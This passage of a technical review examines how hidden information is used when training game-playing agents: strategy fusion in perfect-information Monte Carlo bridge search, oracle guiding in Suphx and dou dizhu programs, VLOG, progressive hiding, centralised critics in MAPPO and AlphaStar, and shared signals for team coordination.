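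*PAST* (2026) proves that a perfect teacher may teach its student nothing. The task is to write T identical bits. A student that picks each bit at random succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or 1 in 512 for ten bits. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and writes that bit in every place, so it always succeeds. The student cannot know this bit in advance, so to the student the teacher's advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Training changes nothing because the student already picks its bits with those odds.

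In *DOPD* (2026), giving the extra information only to the teacher improved performance modestly very early in training, but performance then declined. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this work, attributes the problem to the kind of information the teacher receives, not to self-distillation itself. That fits the card games, where the harm depends on whether the hidden facts change the teacher's move.

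### Averaging values instead of moves

A program can also use the full-information player's evaluations of positions without copying its moves. Bridge programs did this long before deep learning, using perfect-information Monte Carlo search (PIMC) during play.

1. The program deals the unseen cards at random in a way that fits what it has observed.
2. For each legal move, it works out or estimates the final score if everybody plays on with open cards.
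3. It repeats this for many deals and plays the move with the best average.

The table applies PIMC to the peek game, with the earlier "wait" move added, which costs nothing and reveals nothing.

| Move | Average open-card value | Most the real player can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Safe | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Peek | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Wait | 0.64 | 0.20 |

Without the wait move, PIMC would choose to peek, which copying never does. With the wait move, PIMC waits, because it assumes that the player will know the card by the next move. Ian Frank and David Basin named this error strategy fusion in their 1998 critique of the method in bridge. The method wrongly assumes that a player can choose different moves in positions it cannot tell apart. More samples do not help, because the estimate for each deal is already exact.

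*Monte Carlo Methods*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, describes the same habit in the bridge program GIB, which tended to put off important decisions and gathered information mostly by accident.

Strategy fusion can also make a player too pessimistic. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can leave for a payoff of −0.6. PIMC evaluates staying as if the opponent could see the first player's choice and always beat it, so it values staying at −1 and leaves. In the real game the opponent has to guess, and staying is worth 0.

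The other error Frank and Basin identified, non-locality, concerns which deals are likely. In a game with open cards, the value of a position depends only on what can happen from there. With hidden cards, it also depends on what the other players could have done earlier. For example, the landlord who passed on a pair of sevens probably does not hold the eights. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two possible deals. In the first, the opponent could have won at once. The game has continued, so the deal must be the second, but PIMC still treats both as possible and moves at random. A full-information critic trained through self-play largely avoids this mistake, because it sees deals in proportions that reflect how the opponents play.

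### When open-card search plays well

Despite these errors, PIMC produced strong programs. At the 1998 world bridge championship, GIB used 500 sampled deals at a time and finished 12th in a card-play contest against 34 of the world's best players. *The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2021) still describes PIMC as the state of the art in computer bridge. But in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998), Monte Carlo sampling solved only 66% of a large set of bridge problems, while an algorithm designed to reduce these errors solved over 95%.

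Long and colleagues looked for the features of a game that make PIMC work. They generated 10,000 small artificial games for each combination of settings, each game with eight moves and 64 possible deals, and played PIMC against an equilibrium player. PIMC did worst when the last move often decided the winner. In such games open-card search always finds a win later on, so the early moves seem not to matter. PIMC did very well when the player's information set shrank quickly, because the game soon became an open-card game.

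Skat and hearts have favourable values on both counts. In most late positions of these games, the remaining choices no longer affect who wins, and every card played narrows down the possible deals. Results from artificial games with similar values suggest that PIMC would lose about 0.1 points per game to an equilibrium player, on a scale from −1 to 1. Long and colleagues also checked 3,000 skat endgames that were still undecided with three tricks to go. In these endgames, PIMC's mistakes lost it 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a near-equilibrium solution. Only about 15% of games are undecided that late, so the loss comes to 11.3 points over a tournament of 180 deals. Luck alone typically changes a tournament score by hundreds of points. The test covered only the last three tricks, so it gives little information about mistakes earlier in the hand.

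Poker is different because the players' cards stay hidden until the end. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, PIMC matched the equilibrium result against an equilibrium opponent. Against a best-responding opponent, it lost 0.166 bets per game in the second seat, where an equilibrium player wins 0.056. A player can therefore do well against ordinary opponents and still be highly exploitable.

### Reducing strategy fusion

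Arjonilla and colleagues also use open-card estimates, but only at the end of a small game tree covering the next few moves. Within the tree, their program requires a player to make the same choice in all positions the player cannot tell apart. The program needs to look only two moves ahead to find that waiting is worth 0.20 rather than 0.64.

Arjonilla and colleagues tested the delay over 500 games per setting against PIMC, which had one second per move. In a small version of dark chess, where players see only the enemy pieces they could capture, their program had 100 seconds per move. It won 45% of games when its search treated all pieces as visible after one move, 65% after two and 80% after three. The delay brought no improvement in a trick-taking card game or in Battleship, where both players see most of what happens. They prove that a longer delay never increases the number of information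 sets with strategy fusion, but fewer such sets do not guarantee better play. Against a different opponent in dark chess, a two-move delay did worse than a one-move delay.

Open-card values can also serve as training targets. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024), in *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets*, train a network that has only the player's view to predict the average open-card value of the positions it might be in. They tested how best to divide a fixed number of evaluations between sampling more views and sampling more possible boards for each view. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, where players see only part of the board, they had a million evaluations from an ordinary chess engine. Sampling about three boards for each of about 333,000 views worked best. One board per view gave targets that were too noisy, and 1,000 boards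 per view left only about 1,000 views to learn from.

A better average does not remove strategy fusion, because the target is wrong. A network trained this way on the peek game would accurately learn the wrong value for waiting, 0.64. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that such counterexamples are easy to construct. Their other test, predicting how often a starting poker hand wins once all the cards are dealt, avoids the problem because it involves no further decisions.

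*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this by making one plan for all the boards it samples. It adapts AlphaZero, the self-play program for chess and Go, to games with hidden pieces. An earlier adaptation, AlphaZe**, searches each sampled board separately and then averages the recommended moves. MAPLE builds a single search tree, tries each sequence of moves on five sampled boards at once and averages the network's evaluations. A second network picks the five boards from 50 candidates by how well they fit what the player has observed.

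Each program played 1,500 games against the same pool of opponents. In Phantom Go, where players cannot see the other side's stones, AlphaZe** won 59.0% of games and MAPLE 88.5%. With randomly chosen boards, MAPLE still won 76.9%, so the shared tree accounts for much of the gain. In Dark Hex, played on a larger board, AlphaZe** won 67.9% and MAPLE 82.2%, but MAPLE with random boards won only 60.8%. The shared tree helped in Dark Hex only when the program also guessed the hidden stones well.

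MAPLE's evaluation network receives a complete board, but it learns from the results of games between players who could not see the whole board. Its values are therefore closer to those of PTIE's full-information critic than to those of an open-card solver. Unlike PTIE, MAPLE still uses this network in real games, where it has to evaluate guessed boards.

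## Can the policy see the hidden information first and lose it gradually?

Copying goes wrong because the student imitates a player that sees information the student cannot. Oracle guiding trains a single policy without a separate teacher. The policy starts with full information and gradually loses its hidden inputs, as in Suphx, the mahjong program by Li and colleagues.

### Masking the tiles

In Japanese mahjong, four players hold 13 tiles each. On each turn, a player draws a tile from a face-down stock, called the wall, and discards one. The first player to complete a winning hand wins the round, and a player whose discard completes someone else's hand loses points. A player who could see the other hands and the wall would know which discards are safe and which tiles are coming.

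Suphx began by imitating top human players. The network that chooses discards learned from 15 million recorded examples, and reinforcement learning then improved it. Li and colleagues first trained a version of this network that could see all the tiles, and then masked the hidden ones at random. The training objective was

E[ π_new(a | x, δy) / π_old(a | x, δy) · A(x, δy, a) ]

Here x is what a real player would see, y is the hidden information, and δ is a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the entries of y. Each entry of δ is 1 with probability γ. The policy π_old is the slightly older version that played the recorded games, π_new is the version in training, and A is the advantage of move a given the same masked input. γ starts at 1, so the player sees everything, and the program gradually lowers it to 0, when every hidden entry is blank.

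Training continues after that with two changes. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, drops to a tenth of its earlier value. The program also discards any move for which the ratio π_new/π_old is above a threshold, since a few such moves could dominate an update. Li and colleagues found that without these changes, the continued training was unstable and brought no further improvement.

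They had also tried plain distillation, or copying a full-information player. It worked poorly, which they blamed on the teacher's strength being "far beyond the capacity of a normal agent". The imitation gap suggests a different reason, which would also apply to a mediocre teacher. In preliminary experiments, they had more success training both players together and limiting how far apart the two policies could drift.

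### What the policy has to unlearn

In PTIE, hidden cards affect the policy only through the advantage. In oracle guiding they are inputs to the policy, so as long as γ is above 0, training improves the policy for a game with partly open tiles. Only the final stage trains it for the real game, and the hidden information can help there only by providing a better starting point.

The starting point can also be worse. Suppose we add a move to the bold/safe game that lets the player wait once, costs 0.05 and reveals nothing. A real player should never use it. Now suppose the training program draws a new mask at every move and has just blanked out the card. If the player waits, the card will be visible at the next move with probability γ, so waiting is worth

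0.64γ + 0.20(1 − γ) − 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.44γ

This exceeds 0.20, the value of going bold at once, whenever γ is above about 0.11. The policy therefore learns to wait during most of the masking stage and has to drop the habit near the end. PTIE's critic would never value waiting above 0.15, because its policy never gets to see the card. (A mask that stayed the same for a whole game would avoid this problem.)

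Peeking causes the opposite problem. While the card is visible, the policy learns not to peek, and it may have stopped trying to by the time it needs to. Unlike a policy trained only to copy, it can still recover, because it learns from its own results and the reward for randomness keeps it exploring to some extent.

Suphx's style of play shows either that such recovery is possible or that habits from its early imitation of humans survived. Li and colleagues describe Suphx as very good at holding on to safe tiles in case an opponent suddenly threatens to win. A player who sees every hand has much less use for such a reserve. Suphx's discards completed an opponent's hand in 10.06% of rounds, compared with 11.42% and 12.16% for two earlier programs.

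### How much did it help Suphx?

Li and colleagues compared two versions of the program, one trained with oracle guiding and one without. Both started from the same imitation-trained network and were rewarded for each round according to its effect on the final placing. Each version trained on 1.5 million games, which took two days on 44 graphics cards, and then played a million games against three copies of a weaker imitation-trained player.

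The measure was stable rank, which estimates a player's long-run level in dan, the grades used on the Japanese mahjong site Tenhou. The guided version scored higher. The paper shows the gain in a box plot but does not state its size. Each box summarises 1,000 overlapping samples of 800,000 games from the same million, so its width reflects luck in the test games, not how much a second training run might have differed.

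The two versions also differed in more than the hidden inputs. The guided version finished training with a much lower learning rate and a filter on extreme updates, and either might have helped the ordinary version too. Li and colleagues do not report a run that tests this. Their comparison after 1.5 million games also does not support their claim that guiding makes learning "much faster", because the guided version might equally be able to reach a higher final strength.

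The full Suphx, trained on 2.5 million games, then played 5,760 games on Tenhou. Its stable rank was 8.74 dan, compared with 7.46 for a pool of top human players in the same room and about 6.6 for each of the two earlier programs. This is strong evidence for the whole system, but we can't tell from it how much oracle guiding contributed, because Suphx also had the reward predictor and more than 100 hand-designed inputs computed by looking ahead to possible winning hands.

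### Oracle guiding in dou dizhu

DouZero can't use PTIE because it has no separate actor. Oracle guiding avoids this problem because it removes the hidden cards from the network's input before any real game. In 2024, Luo, Tan and colleagues added it to DouZero in *Enhanced DouDiZhu Card Game Strategy Using Oracle Guiding* and named the result OADMCDou.

Their network predicts the final score of each legal move from the player's own view and the other players' cards, with the latter multiplied by a factor λ. Over the first 20 days of training, λ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. Ten days of training without hidden cards follow. (Much of the paper calls the other players' cards "imperfect information" and the player's own cards "perfect information", which reverses the usual labels.)

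Taken literally, this formula does not remove information gradually. At λ = 0.1, a card in an opponent's hand appears as 0.1 instead of 1, which still distinguishes it from a card the opponent doesn't have. The network can compensate with larger weights until λ is very close to 0, so it may lose the information quite suddenly. All three players also see the hidden cards during this stage, so they get little practice in working out a hand from what its owner plays.

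OADMCDou's second new component limits how far an update can move a prediction. It keeps the ratio of the new prediction to the old one within a fixed band, much as PPO does for move probabilities. It also cuts off predictions outside the range of possible scores.

Luo and colleagues tested the components separately. They trained every variant for 30 days on one server with a single graphics card, retrained DouZero on the same machine, and played all of them against the published DouZero.

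- With guiding alone, the program did better than the retrained DouZero but still lost to the published one.
- With the limit on updates alone, it roughly drew level with the published DouZero.
- With both, it won by 0.104 points per game, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.041.

Another variant could see all the cards in both training and testing. It clearly outplayed the retrained DouZero but did not beat the published DouZero, which could see only its own hand. (Luo and colleagues call this variant PerfectDou, but it is not the 2022 program.) A well-trained player that sees every card should win easily, so these programs had probably not trained long enough to approach their limits. The experiment therefore measures how quickly they learn with limited training.

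It is still a cleaner test of hidden inputs than the one for Suphx. The guided and retrained versions of DouZero had the same hardware and training time, and differed mainly in whether the network saw the other hands at first. The last two results in the list suggest that guiding adds about 0.1 points per game beyond the gain from limiting updates. That estimate comes from comparing separate matches, and the experiment does not show how much results vary between training runs.

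The full program also played 10,000 decks against each of five opponents.

| Opponent | OADMCDou's average lead in points per game |
|---|---|
| DouZero, published version | 0.104 ± 0.041 |
| DouZero+, retrained | 0.345 ± 0.024 |
| WagerWin, retrained | 0.399 ± 0.035 |
| Imitation of expert players | 0.823 ± 0.036 |
| CQL, an earlier reinforcement learning program | 1.782 ± 0.046 |

DouZero+ and WagerWin both extend DouZero, but their developers had not released trained models, so Luo and colleagues retrained them on their own small server. Both retrained versions were weaker than the published DouZero. OADMCDou's large leads over these retrained versions are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against the originals.

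### A penalty instead of a schedule

Oracle guiding needs a schedule for removing the hidden inputs. *Variational Oracle Guiding for Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Kozuno and colleagues, 2022) replaces the schedule with a penalty. Its method, VLOG, uses two encoders, which are networks that turn a position into a probability distribution over short numerical summaries. One encoder receives only the player's view, and the other also receives the hidden information.

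During training, the program predicts the value of each move from a summary drawn from the better-informed encoder. It then minimises

prediction error + β · KL(informed summary ‖ own-view summary)

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Hidden details that improve the predictions can enter the informed summary, but the penalty is larger the harder they are to guess from the player's own view. In play, the program uses only the own-view encoder. Training can adjust the weight β automatically, raising it when the divergence is above a chosen target and lowering it when it is below.

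Han and colleagues report good results on tasks from video games to mahjong. Fang, Zeng and colleagues make a more direct comparison with Suphx's method in *Mastering the Game of Mahjong with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a student project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They trained four players on Han and colleagues' collection of expert games, with the same network design and learning settings. One used VLOG, one gradually lost its hidden inputs as in Suphx, one copied a full-information teacher, and one never received hidden information. They tested each in 1,000 matches.

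| Training method | Average payoff | Finished first | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLOG | 1.48 | 37.1% | 35.3% |
| Gradual masking | −1.11 | 33.0% | 30.9% |
| Copying a full-information player | −2.72 | 29.0% | 27.1% |
| No hidden information | 2.23 | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Gradual masking gave no visible benefit over training without hidden information. Fang and colleagues prefer to judge by the two percentages, where VLOG leads, because payoffs in mahjong depend heavily on luck. They call VLOG's lead of about four percentage points over gradual masking a significant leap in skill. But with 1,000 matches, the standard error of that difference is about 2 percentage points, so the evidence is modest. The payoffs are even less informative, with a standard error of about 1.2 for each player.

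The players in this test also learned from recorded human games, whereas Suphx's guiding took place during self-play. Gradual masking could work better when the policy can try new habits and see the results.

### Mahjong programs that do without it

The developer of Mortal, a strong open-source mahjong program, tried oracle guiding and then removed it. The reference notes for Hydra, another mahjong project, quote the developer as saying that it "didn't bring improvements". The notes give no measurements, so this is weak evidence, but the developer had good reason to keep the feature if it worked. The same notes list Tencent's LuckyJ as the strongest known mahjong program, with a stable rank of 10.68 dan. They attribute its strength to self-play and to search during games, without mentioning oracle guiding.

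The more recent *Mahjax* (Nishimori, Okano and colleagues, 2026) also uses simpler training. It presents a fast mahjong simulator and trains an example player on it by imitating a rule-based program and then running PPO. The player improved on its imitation-trained starting point without any hidden inputs. The experiment was meant to test the simulator and did not include oracle guiding, so it shows only that training can work without oracle guiding.

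TanyaoDojo's *Mahjong AI checkpoints* describes a 2026 hobby-scale project that instead used PPO to train a mahjong player with a critic that saw all four hands. The critic's prediction error fell from 0.102 to 0.001, but the player became roughly 3 placement points per game weaker against Mortal, with margins of error nearly as large as that drop. The project's three other attempts at reinforcement learning also failed, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to the hidden information. TanyaoDojo suspects the problem is in the step from advantages to policy updates.

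### Progressive hiding

The programs described so far use neural networks, where many things change at once. In *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, Heymann and Lanctot (2025) study a simpler setting where they can prove some results. They compare their method to teaching a child a card game by playing the first few hands face up.

The learner's policy μ receives extra information throughout training, but pays a penalty for using it. To calculate the penalty, the program averages μ over all positions that look the same to a real player, in the same way that copying averages the moves of a full-information player. The result, μ̄, is a policy that a real player can follow. Training then maximises

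expected score of μ − λ · E‖μ − μ̄‖²

where the last term is the average squared distance between the two policies' move probabilities. With λ = 0, the learner uses the hidden information freely. A large λ makes it behave almost the same way in all positions it is not supposed to distinguish.

We can solve this exactly for the bold/safe game. The learner always goes bold against a Low card, and the penalty determines how often it does so against a High one.

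| λ | Bold against High | Bold in the averaged policy | Real score of the averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 0.160 |
| 1 | 54% | 82% | 0.182 |
| 5 | 91% | 96% | 0.196 |
| Very large | about 100% | about 100% | about 0.200 |

Without a penalty, the averaged policy is the copy from the previous section, which scores 0.16. As the penalty grows, the averaged policy approaches the best policy for a player who cannot see the card.

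Heymann and Lanctot combine this penalty with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method behind several strong poker programs. Regret is the amount a learner could have gained by always making the best single choice in hindsight. CFR keeps a separate small learner for each information set and makes each one's average regret shrink. In progressive hiding, one round works like this:

1. At every position the better-informed player can distinguish, a learner chooses its move probabilities.
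2. The program averages these probabilities over positions that look the same to the real player.
3. Each learner receives a score for every move, which combines the expected result with the penalty for departing from the average. The score also includes penalties that the move causes later in the game.
4. The learners update their choices, and the next round begins.

The program returns the averaged policy at the end, so the result is playable for any value of λ. Despite the method's name, the learner's input always includes the extra information. The penalty may grow over time, but Heymann and Lanctot found that a constant penalty, chosen by trying several values, also seemed to work.

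Heymann and Lanctot's main theorem concerns teams. CFR's guarantee requires perfect recall, meaning that a player remembers everything it has seen and done. Two partners with separate hands break this condition when treated as one player, because that player forgets the first partner's hand when the second partner moves. Revealing the right information restores perfect recall. They prove that total regret in the relaxed game, including penalties, is then at most the sum of the local regrets. This bound does not guarantee a good policy in the original game.

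They also bound how far the learner can stay from a playable policy. With a constant λ, the average squared distance is at most the regret plus twice the largest payoff, all divided by λ. The bound is useful only when λ is large. In one of their experiments, λ is 0.05 and the largest payoff has absolute value 10, so the bound is at least 400, while the squared distance for a single decision cannot exceed 2.

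That experiment is a cooperative version of matching pennies. Alice is told whether the pennies should be the same or different and then chooses heads or tails. Bob sees her choice but not the instruction. He can pass, which scores 0, or choose heads or tails. If he chooses, the partners score 1 if the pennies fit the instruction and −10 if they don't. They can always score 1 if Alice uses her choice as a signal, for example heads for "same" and tails for "different". But while she plays at random, a guess by Bob scores −4.5 on average. He therefore learns to pass, and then Alice has no reason to signal.

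Showing Bob the instruction during training breaks the deadlock, because he learns the right answer for each instruction and the penalty gives Alice a reason to signal. If her choice reveals nothing, Bob's moves after heads average out to 50/50, and his penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If her choice always reveals the instruction, he no longer needs the extra information and the penalty is 0. In 1,000 attempts of 400 episodes each, ordinary CFR never reached an expected score above 0.95, while progressive hiding did so in 48%.

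In Trade Comm, two players each have an item and can send one message before both secretly propose a trade. They score only if both proposals match the items they have. Over 100 runs in each of two versions of the game, progressive hiding reached the best score faster and more often than the same learner trained without seeing the hidden information. It helped even when the extra information was not enough to restore perfect recall.

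These two experiments isolate the benefit of hidden information better than any of the mahjong or dou dizhu tests, because the ordinary learner differs only in what it sees and in the penalty that comes with it. But the games are tiny, and the main difficulty in both is getting the players to agree on a signal, while mahjong players mostly have to act against opponents whose hands they can't see. Heymann and Lanctot leave competitive games to future work.

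Their largest test was a small bidding game based on bridge, in which each partner holds one of 12 hands. The best score in 50 training runs was 20.76, compared with 20.32 for the best policy without coordination and almost 21 for CAPI, an earlier method. Progressive hiding needed 75 episodes and CAPI needed 100,000. However, the algorithm as they describe it computes expected scores for every decision point in each round, so one episode probably takes much more computation than a single sampled game. They say scaling up is a main limitation and suggest combining the method with sampling and neural networks.

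## How does the method relate to centralised training with decentralised execution?

Yang and colleagues call PTIE a variant of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). In CTDE, several agents train with pooled information and then act separately, each using only what it can observe. For example, developers might train a squad of robots in a simulator using every robot's camera, even though each robot will later have only its own. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined CTDE. He applies the term to any method that gives agents information or coordination while they learn but not while they act. Most CTDE research concerns teams whose members all receive the same reward.

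### The main algorithms

The most direct way to pool information is to give the critic every agent's observations and actions. MADDPG (2017) and COMA (2018) made this popular. MADDPG handles continuous actions such as steering angles. Its critic estimates how the result would change if one agent acted slightly differently, and training adjusts that agent's policy accordingly. If the agents compete, each has its own critic.

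COMA tries to separate one agent's contribution from its teammates'. It compares the agent's move with the average over the moves the agent might have made, while holding everybody else's moves fixed:

Aᵢ = Q(h, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) · Q(h, b, a₋ᵢ)

h contains what all the agents have seen, a contains all their moves, a₋ᵢ leaves out agent i's move, and b runs over the moves agent i could have made. In the Morning Game of Lyu and colleagues, cereal with milk scores 3, pickles with vodka scores 1 and mismatches score 0. If both players choose at random, the advantage of cereal is 3 − 1.5 = +1.5 when the partner picks milk and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 when the partner picks vodka. The average is +0.5, which is also the advantage an own-information critic would give.

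MAPPO (2022) is simpler. One critic predicts the team's result from the agents' pooled observations or the simulator's full state, without taking their upcoming actions as input. PPO then updates every agent's policy using advantages computed from these predictions.

QMIX (2018) gives each agent a network that estimates the value of each of its moves from that agent's observations alone, with no separate actor. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen moves into a prediction of the team's result. The true state can influence how it combines them, but a higher value for one agent can never lower the team's predicted result. When each agent picks its own highest-valued move, the team's predicted result is therefore also the highest possible. Developers can discard the mixing network after training, as they would a critic.

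This restriction can lead a team to the wrong moves. An older method adds up the agents' values. If we fit such a sum to random play in the Morning Game, it gives 2 for cereal with milk, 1 for either mismatch and 0 for pickles with vodka. These predictions are wrong, but both players still pick the right item. If cereal with vodka lost 10 points, however, the best-fitting sum would make the players choose pickles with milk, which scores 0. QMIX can combine values more flexibly, but it still cannot accurately represent a game in which an agent's better move depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

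QMIX also needs a common reward. In a two-player game with opposed rewards, the players' total is always zero, so they have nothing to maximise together. In dou dizhu, QMIX could in principle train the two peasants as a team, but it could not include the landlord.

Amato reports that MADDPG and COMA are no longer widely used, although many later methods adopted their centralised critics. CTDE remains the dominant approach to training teams, according to the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers still use MAPPO and QMIX as baselines, as *MA-JEPA* (2026) does with QMIX. *TABX* (2026) introduces a battle simulator and tests both MAPPO and independent PPO, in which each agent's critic receives only that agent's view. Both did well in most scenarios, and independent PPO beat MAPPO in three of them.

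### Team training and PTIE side by side

The table compares CTDE as researchers usually apply it to teams with PTIE as PerfectDou uses it.

| | CTDE for teams | PTIE in PerfectDou |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled information | Teammates' observations, and often the simulator's full state | The hands of both other players |
| Rewards | The same for the whole team | Shared between the peasants, opposed to the landlord's |
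| Other agents' actions | MADDPG and COMA give the critic moves made at the same moment; MAPPO does not | The critic receives past moves, which all players can see anyway |
| Networks | Often one critic, and sometimes one policy, for all agents | A separate model for each of the three roles |
| Available in play | The agent's own observations | The player's own hand and the public moves |

The critics in the two methods also have the same kind of target. Amato stresses that a centralised critic should estimate how well the separate policies will do, not what a central controller with all the information could achieve.

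### Teammates, opponents and the deck

The pooled information can come from teammates, from opponents or from chance events that nobody has seen yet. These sources differ in how much a player can infer during a game. A teammate has reason to play in ways that reveal its cards, while an opponent has reason to hide them or to mislead. Nobody knows the order of a shuffled deck, so nobody's play can reveal it. A full-information critic can use all three sources without biasing the policy's updates.

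Pooling every player's observations does not always reveal the full state. In mahjong, a critic that receives all four hands, such as TanyaoDojo's, still does not receive the upcoming tiles from the wall. Fan and Farina treat each card draw as a move by an extra player, Nature, who acts with fixed probabilities. Their critic combines only the real players' observations, so in Texas hold'em its input includes both hands but not the shared cards still to come.

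In dou dizhu, these distinctions almost disappear. The players receive all 54 cards before play begins, so each can work out which cards the other two hold between them. A critic that sees both peasants' hands can therefore find the landlord's hand by elimination. In the earlier endgame, if the partner holds a king and a three, the landlord must hold two eights. A critic that pooled only the peasants' information would in effect have the same information as PerfectDou's critic for the peasants. Only the landlord, who has no teammate, needs a critic that pools information across opposing sides.

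### Is PerfectDou just MAPPO?

Yang and colleagues distinguish CTDE from PTIE by purpose. They say CTDE builds a value function from all agents' observations and actions for multi-agent tasks in general, while PTIE adds the missing information in imperfect-information games. Fan and Farina do not make this distinction. They describe PerfectDou as "trained by MAPPO" and say their own critic has full-information inputs "as in MAPPO".

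Whether PerfectDou is a form of MAPPO depends on how broadly we define MAPPO. Fan and Farina define CTDE broadly enough to include opposed rewards and a critic that receives the global state. PerfectDou combines PPO, generalised advantage estimation and a critic that sees every hand, so under this definition it is a competitive form of MAPPO. Its opposed rewards do not make it a new kind of method, because MADDPG already allowed for competing agents. If MAPPO means only the original method for teams, PerfectDou differs from it in its opposed rewards, its separate models for the three roles and the bonus it computes from hidden cards.

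PTIE and CTDE still cover different cases. A program learning solitaire could use a critic that sees the face-down cards, which would be PTIE but not CTDE, because with only one player there is nothing to decentralise. Conversely, Amato counts training one policy network shared by teammates as CTDE, even if no critic receives hidden information. "Variant of CTDE" is a fair description of PTIE in dou dizhu, where several players learn together, but not of every possible use of PTIE.

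The most distinctive part of PerfectDou's training is the bonus based on hidden cards, since earlier methods already gave critics extra information. PerfectDou's critic also receives the minimum number of plays each other player needs to empty their hand, so it does not have to learn this from the cards. Similarly, according to Amato, MAPPO could do better when researchers selected only the relevant information for its critic by hand.

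### The precedent in robotics

Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to a single robot with their asymmetric actor-critic. They credit earlier multi-agent research with giving the actor and the critic different inputs. In their simplest simulated task, which is to move a point to a target, the critic receives the point's position and velocity as four numbers, while the policy receives a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. In a harder task, a simulated arm picks up a block and carries it to a position in the air. Pinto and colleagues report that the critic's extra input significantly improved results on these tasks, and that their policies worked on a real arm without real-world training.

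This is weaker evidence for card games than it may seem. Baisero and Amato point out that each image showed virtually the whole workspace with nothing blocking the view. The critic mostly had a more convenient description of things the policy could already see. In dou dizhu, by contrast, the player's own view does not contain enough information to determine the landlord's exact hand.

Researchers have since applied the robotics method to harder problems. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* cites a 2023 drone-racing policy that used it, and applies its own version to a drone that uses a camera to chase another vehicle.

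### AlphaStar and the opponent's view

AlphaStar is a closer precedent because its critic, or value function, was given the opponent's information. In StarCraft II, each player sees enemy units only where their own units can see them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a value function that received both players' observations during training, to reduce the variance of its estimates, while the policy received only its own side's. DeepMind, the company that built AlphaStar, called this a "centralised value baseline" when it announced the project (DeepMind, 2019).

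Vinyals and colleagues also trained a version whose value function did not receive the opponent's observations. Its average win rate was 22%, compared with 82% for the version whose value function did. In a similar test, two other improvements to the learning algorithm together had a smaller effect, raising the win rate from 49% to 82%.

The test used a simpler setting than the full program, with one map and Protoss on both sides. Vinyals and colleagues trained each version to beat a fixed set of opponents, built from ten agents saved during earlier training, to avoid the complications of several agents learning at once. The result therefore does not measure how much the input helps in self-play. The value function could probably also use the opponent's observations to identify which of the ten agents it was facing. That would remove a source of luck that does not exist when a program plays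 only against its current self. Training stopped at 10 billion steps, and more might have closed some of the gap.

### When teammates need a shared signal

A critic with pooled information can assign a high value to a good joint plan that the players may be unable to carry out. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which two teammates and an opponent each choose left or right without seeing the others' choices. The team scores K if both teammates match the opponent, and 0 otherwise.

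If the teammates choose separately, the best they can do against an opponent who knows their policies is to each toss a coin. Both match the opponent a quarter of the time, so the team averages K/4. If they can both see a coin toss that is hidden from the opponent, they can always make the same choice and match the opponent half the time, which doubles their average to K/2. The coin helps only because both teammates see it and the opponent does not, since it carries no information about the game. Two copies of a program could get the same benefit by agreeing on a list of random numbers before the game.

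A full-information critic cannot replace the coin. Suppose all three players choose at random. When the first teammate has gone left, the critic correctly values left at K/2 for the second teammate and right at 0. When the first has gone right, the values swap. The second teammate cannot see which way the first went, so both choices average K/4 and training does not push the policy either way. If both teammates happen to drift towards left, training reinforces the drift, but an opponent who adapts will then go right and the team will get nothing.

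Training the two teammates as a single player would find the plan worth K/2. If developers then split this player into two separate policies, each policy still goes left 50% of the time, but without the shared coin they can no longer coordinate, and the team is back to K/4. This loss is another example of the imitation gap, here between teammates.

In Heymann and Lanctot's cooperative matching-pennies game, the rules already allowed a signal because Bob could see Alice's choice. In the left-or-right game, the developers have to add the signal, which Cacciamani and colleagues do with a method called signal mediated strategies (SIMS).

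1. While the program collects training games, the second teammate can see the first one's move, so the pair can coordinate as if they were one player.
2. The program deletes this extra observation before storing each game.
3. It then trains two separate policies to reproduce the pair's moves. Both receive the same random signal as an extra input, and the program also learns how often each signal should come up.
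4. In play, the program draws a signal before the game starts and gives it to both teammates.

Cacciamani and colleagues tested SIMS on a harder version of the game, in which the team scores 100 for matching the opponent on the left but only 50 on the right. If each player moves once, we calculate that the team can guarantee an average of 33.3 with a shared signal and 17.2 without one. SIMS came close to the best possible result when the training games came from neural fictitious self-play, a method in which players learn to respond to each other's average past behaviour. It was much less stable when the games came from QMIX. Neither QMIX on its own nor a version of MADDPG with a shared signal reached the best possible result. A shared signal is therefore not enough, because training must also teach both players to give it the same meaning. Cacciamani and colleagues suspect that policy-gradient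 methods struggle with these games because rewards are so rare.

Another test of SIMS used a patrol game in which two guards have three moves to reach one of four sites. The attacker picks a site without seeing where the guards are, and the defence succeeds only if both guards are there. After training, both guards went to the same site as each other for each signal. Guards who go together to a random site succeed one time in four, compared with one time in sixteen for guards who each pick a random site independently.

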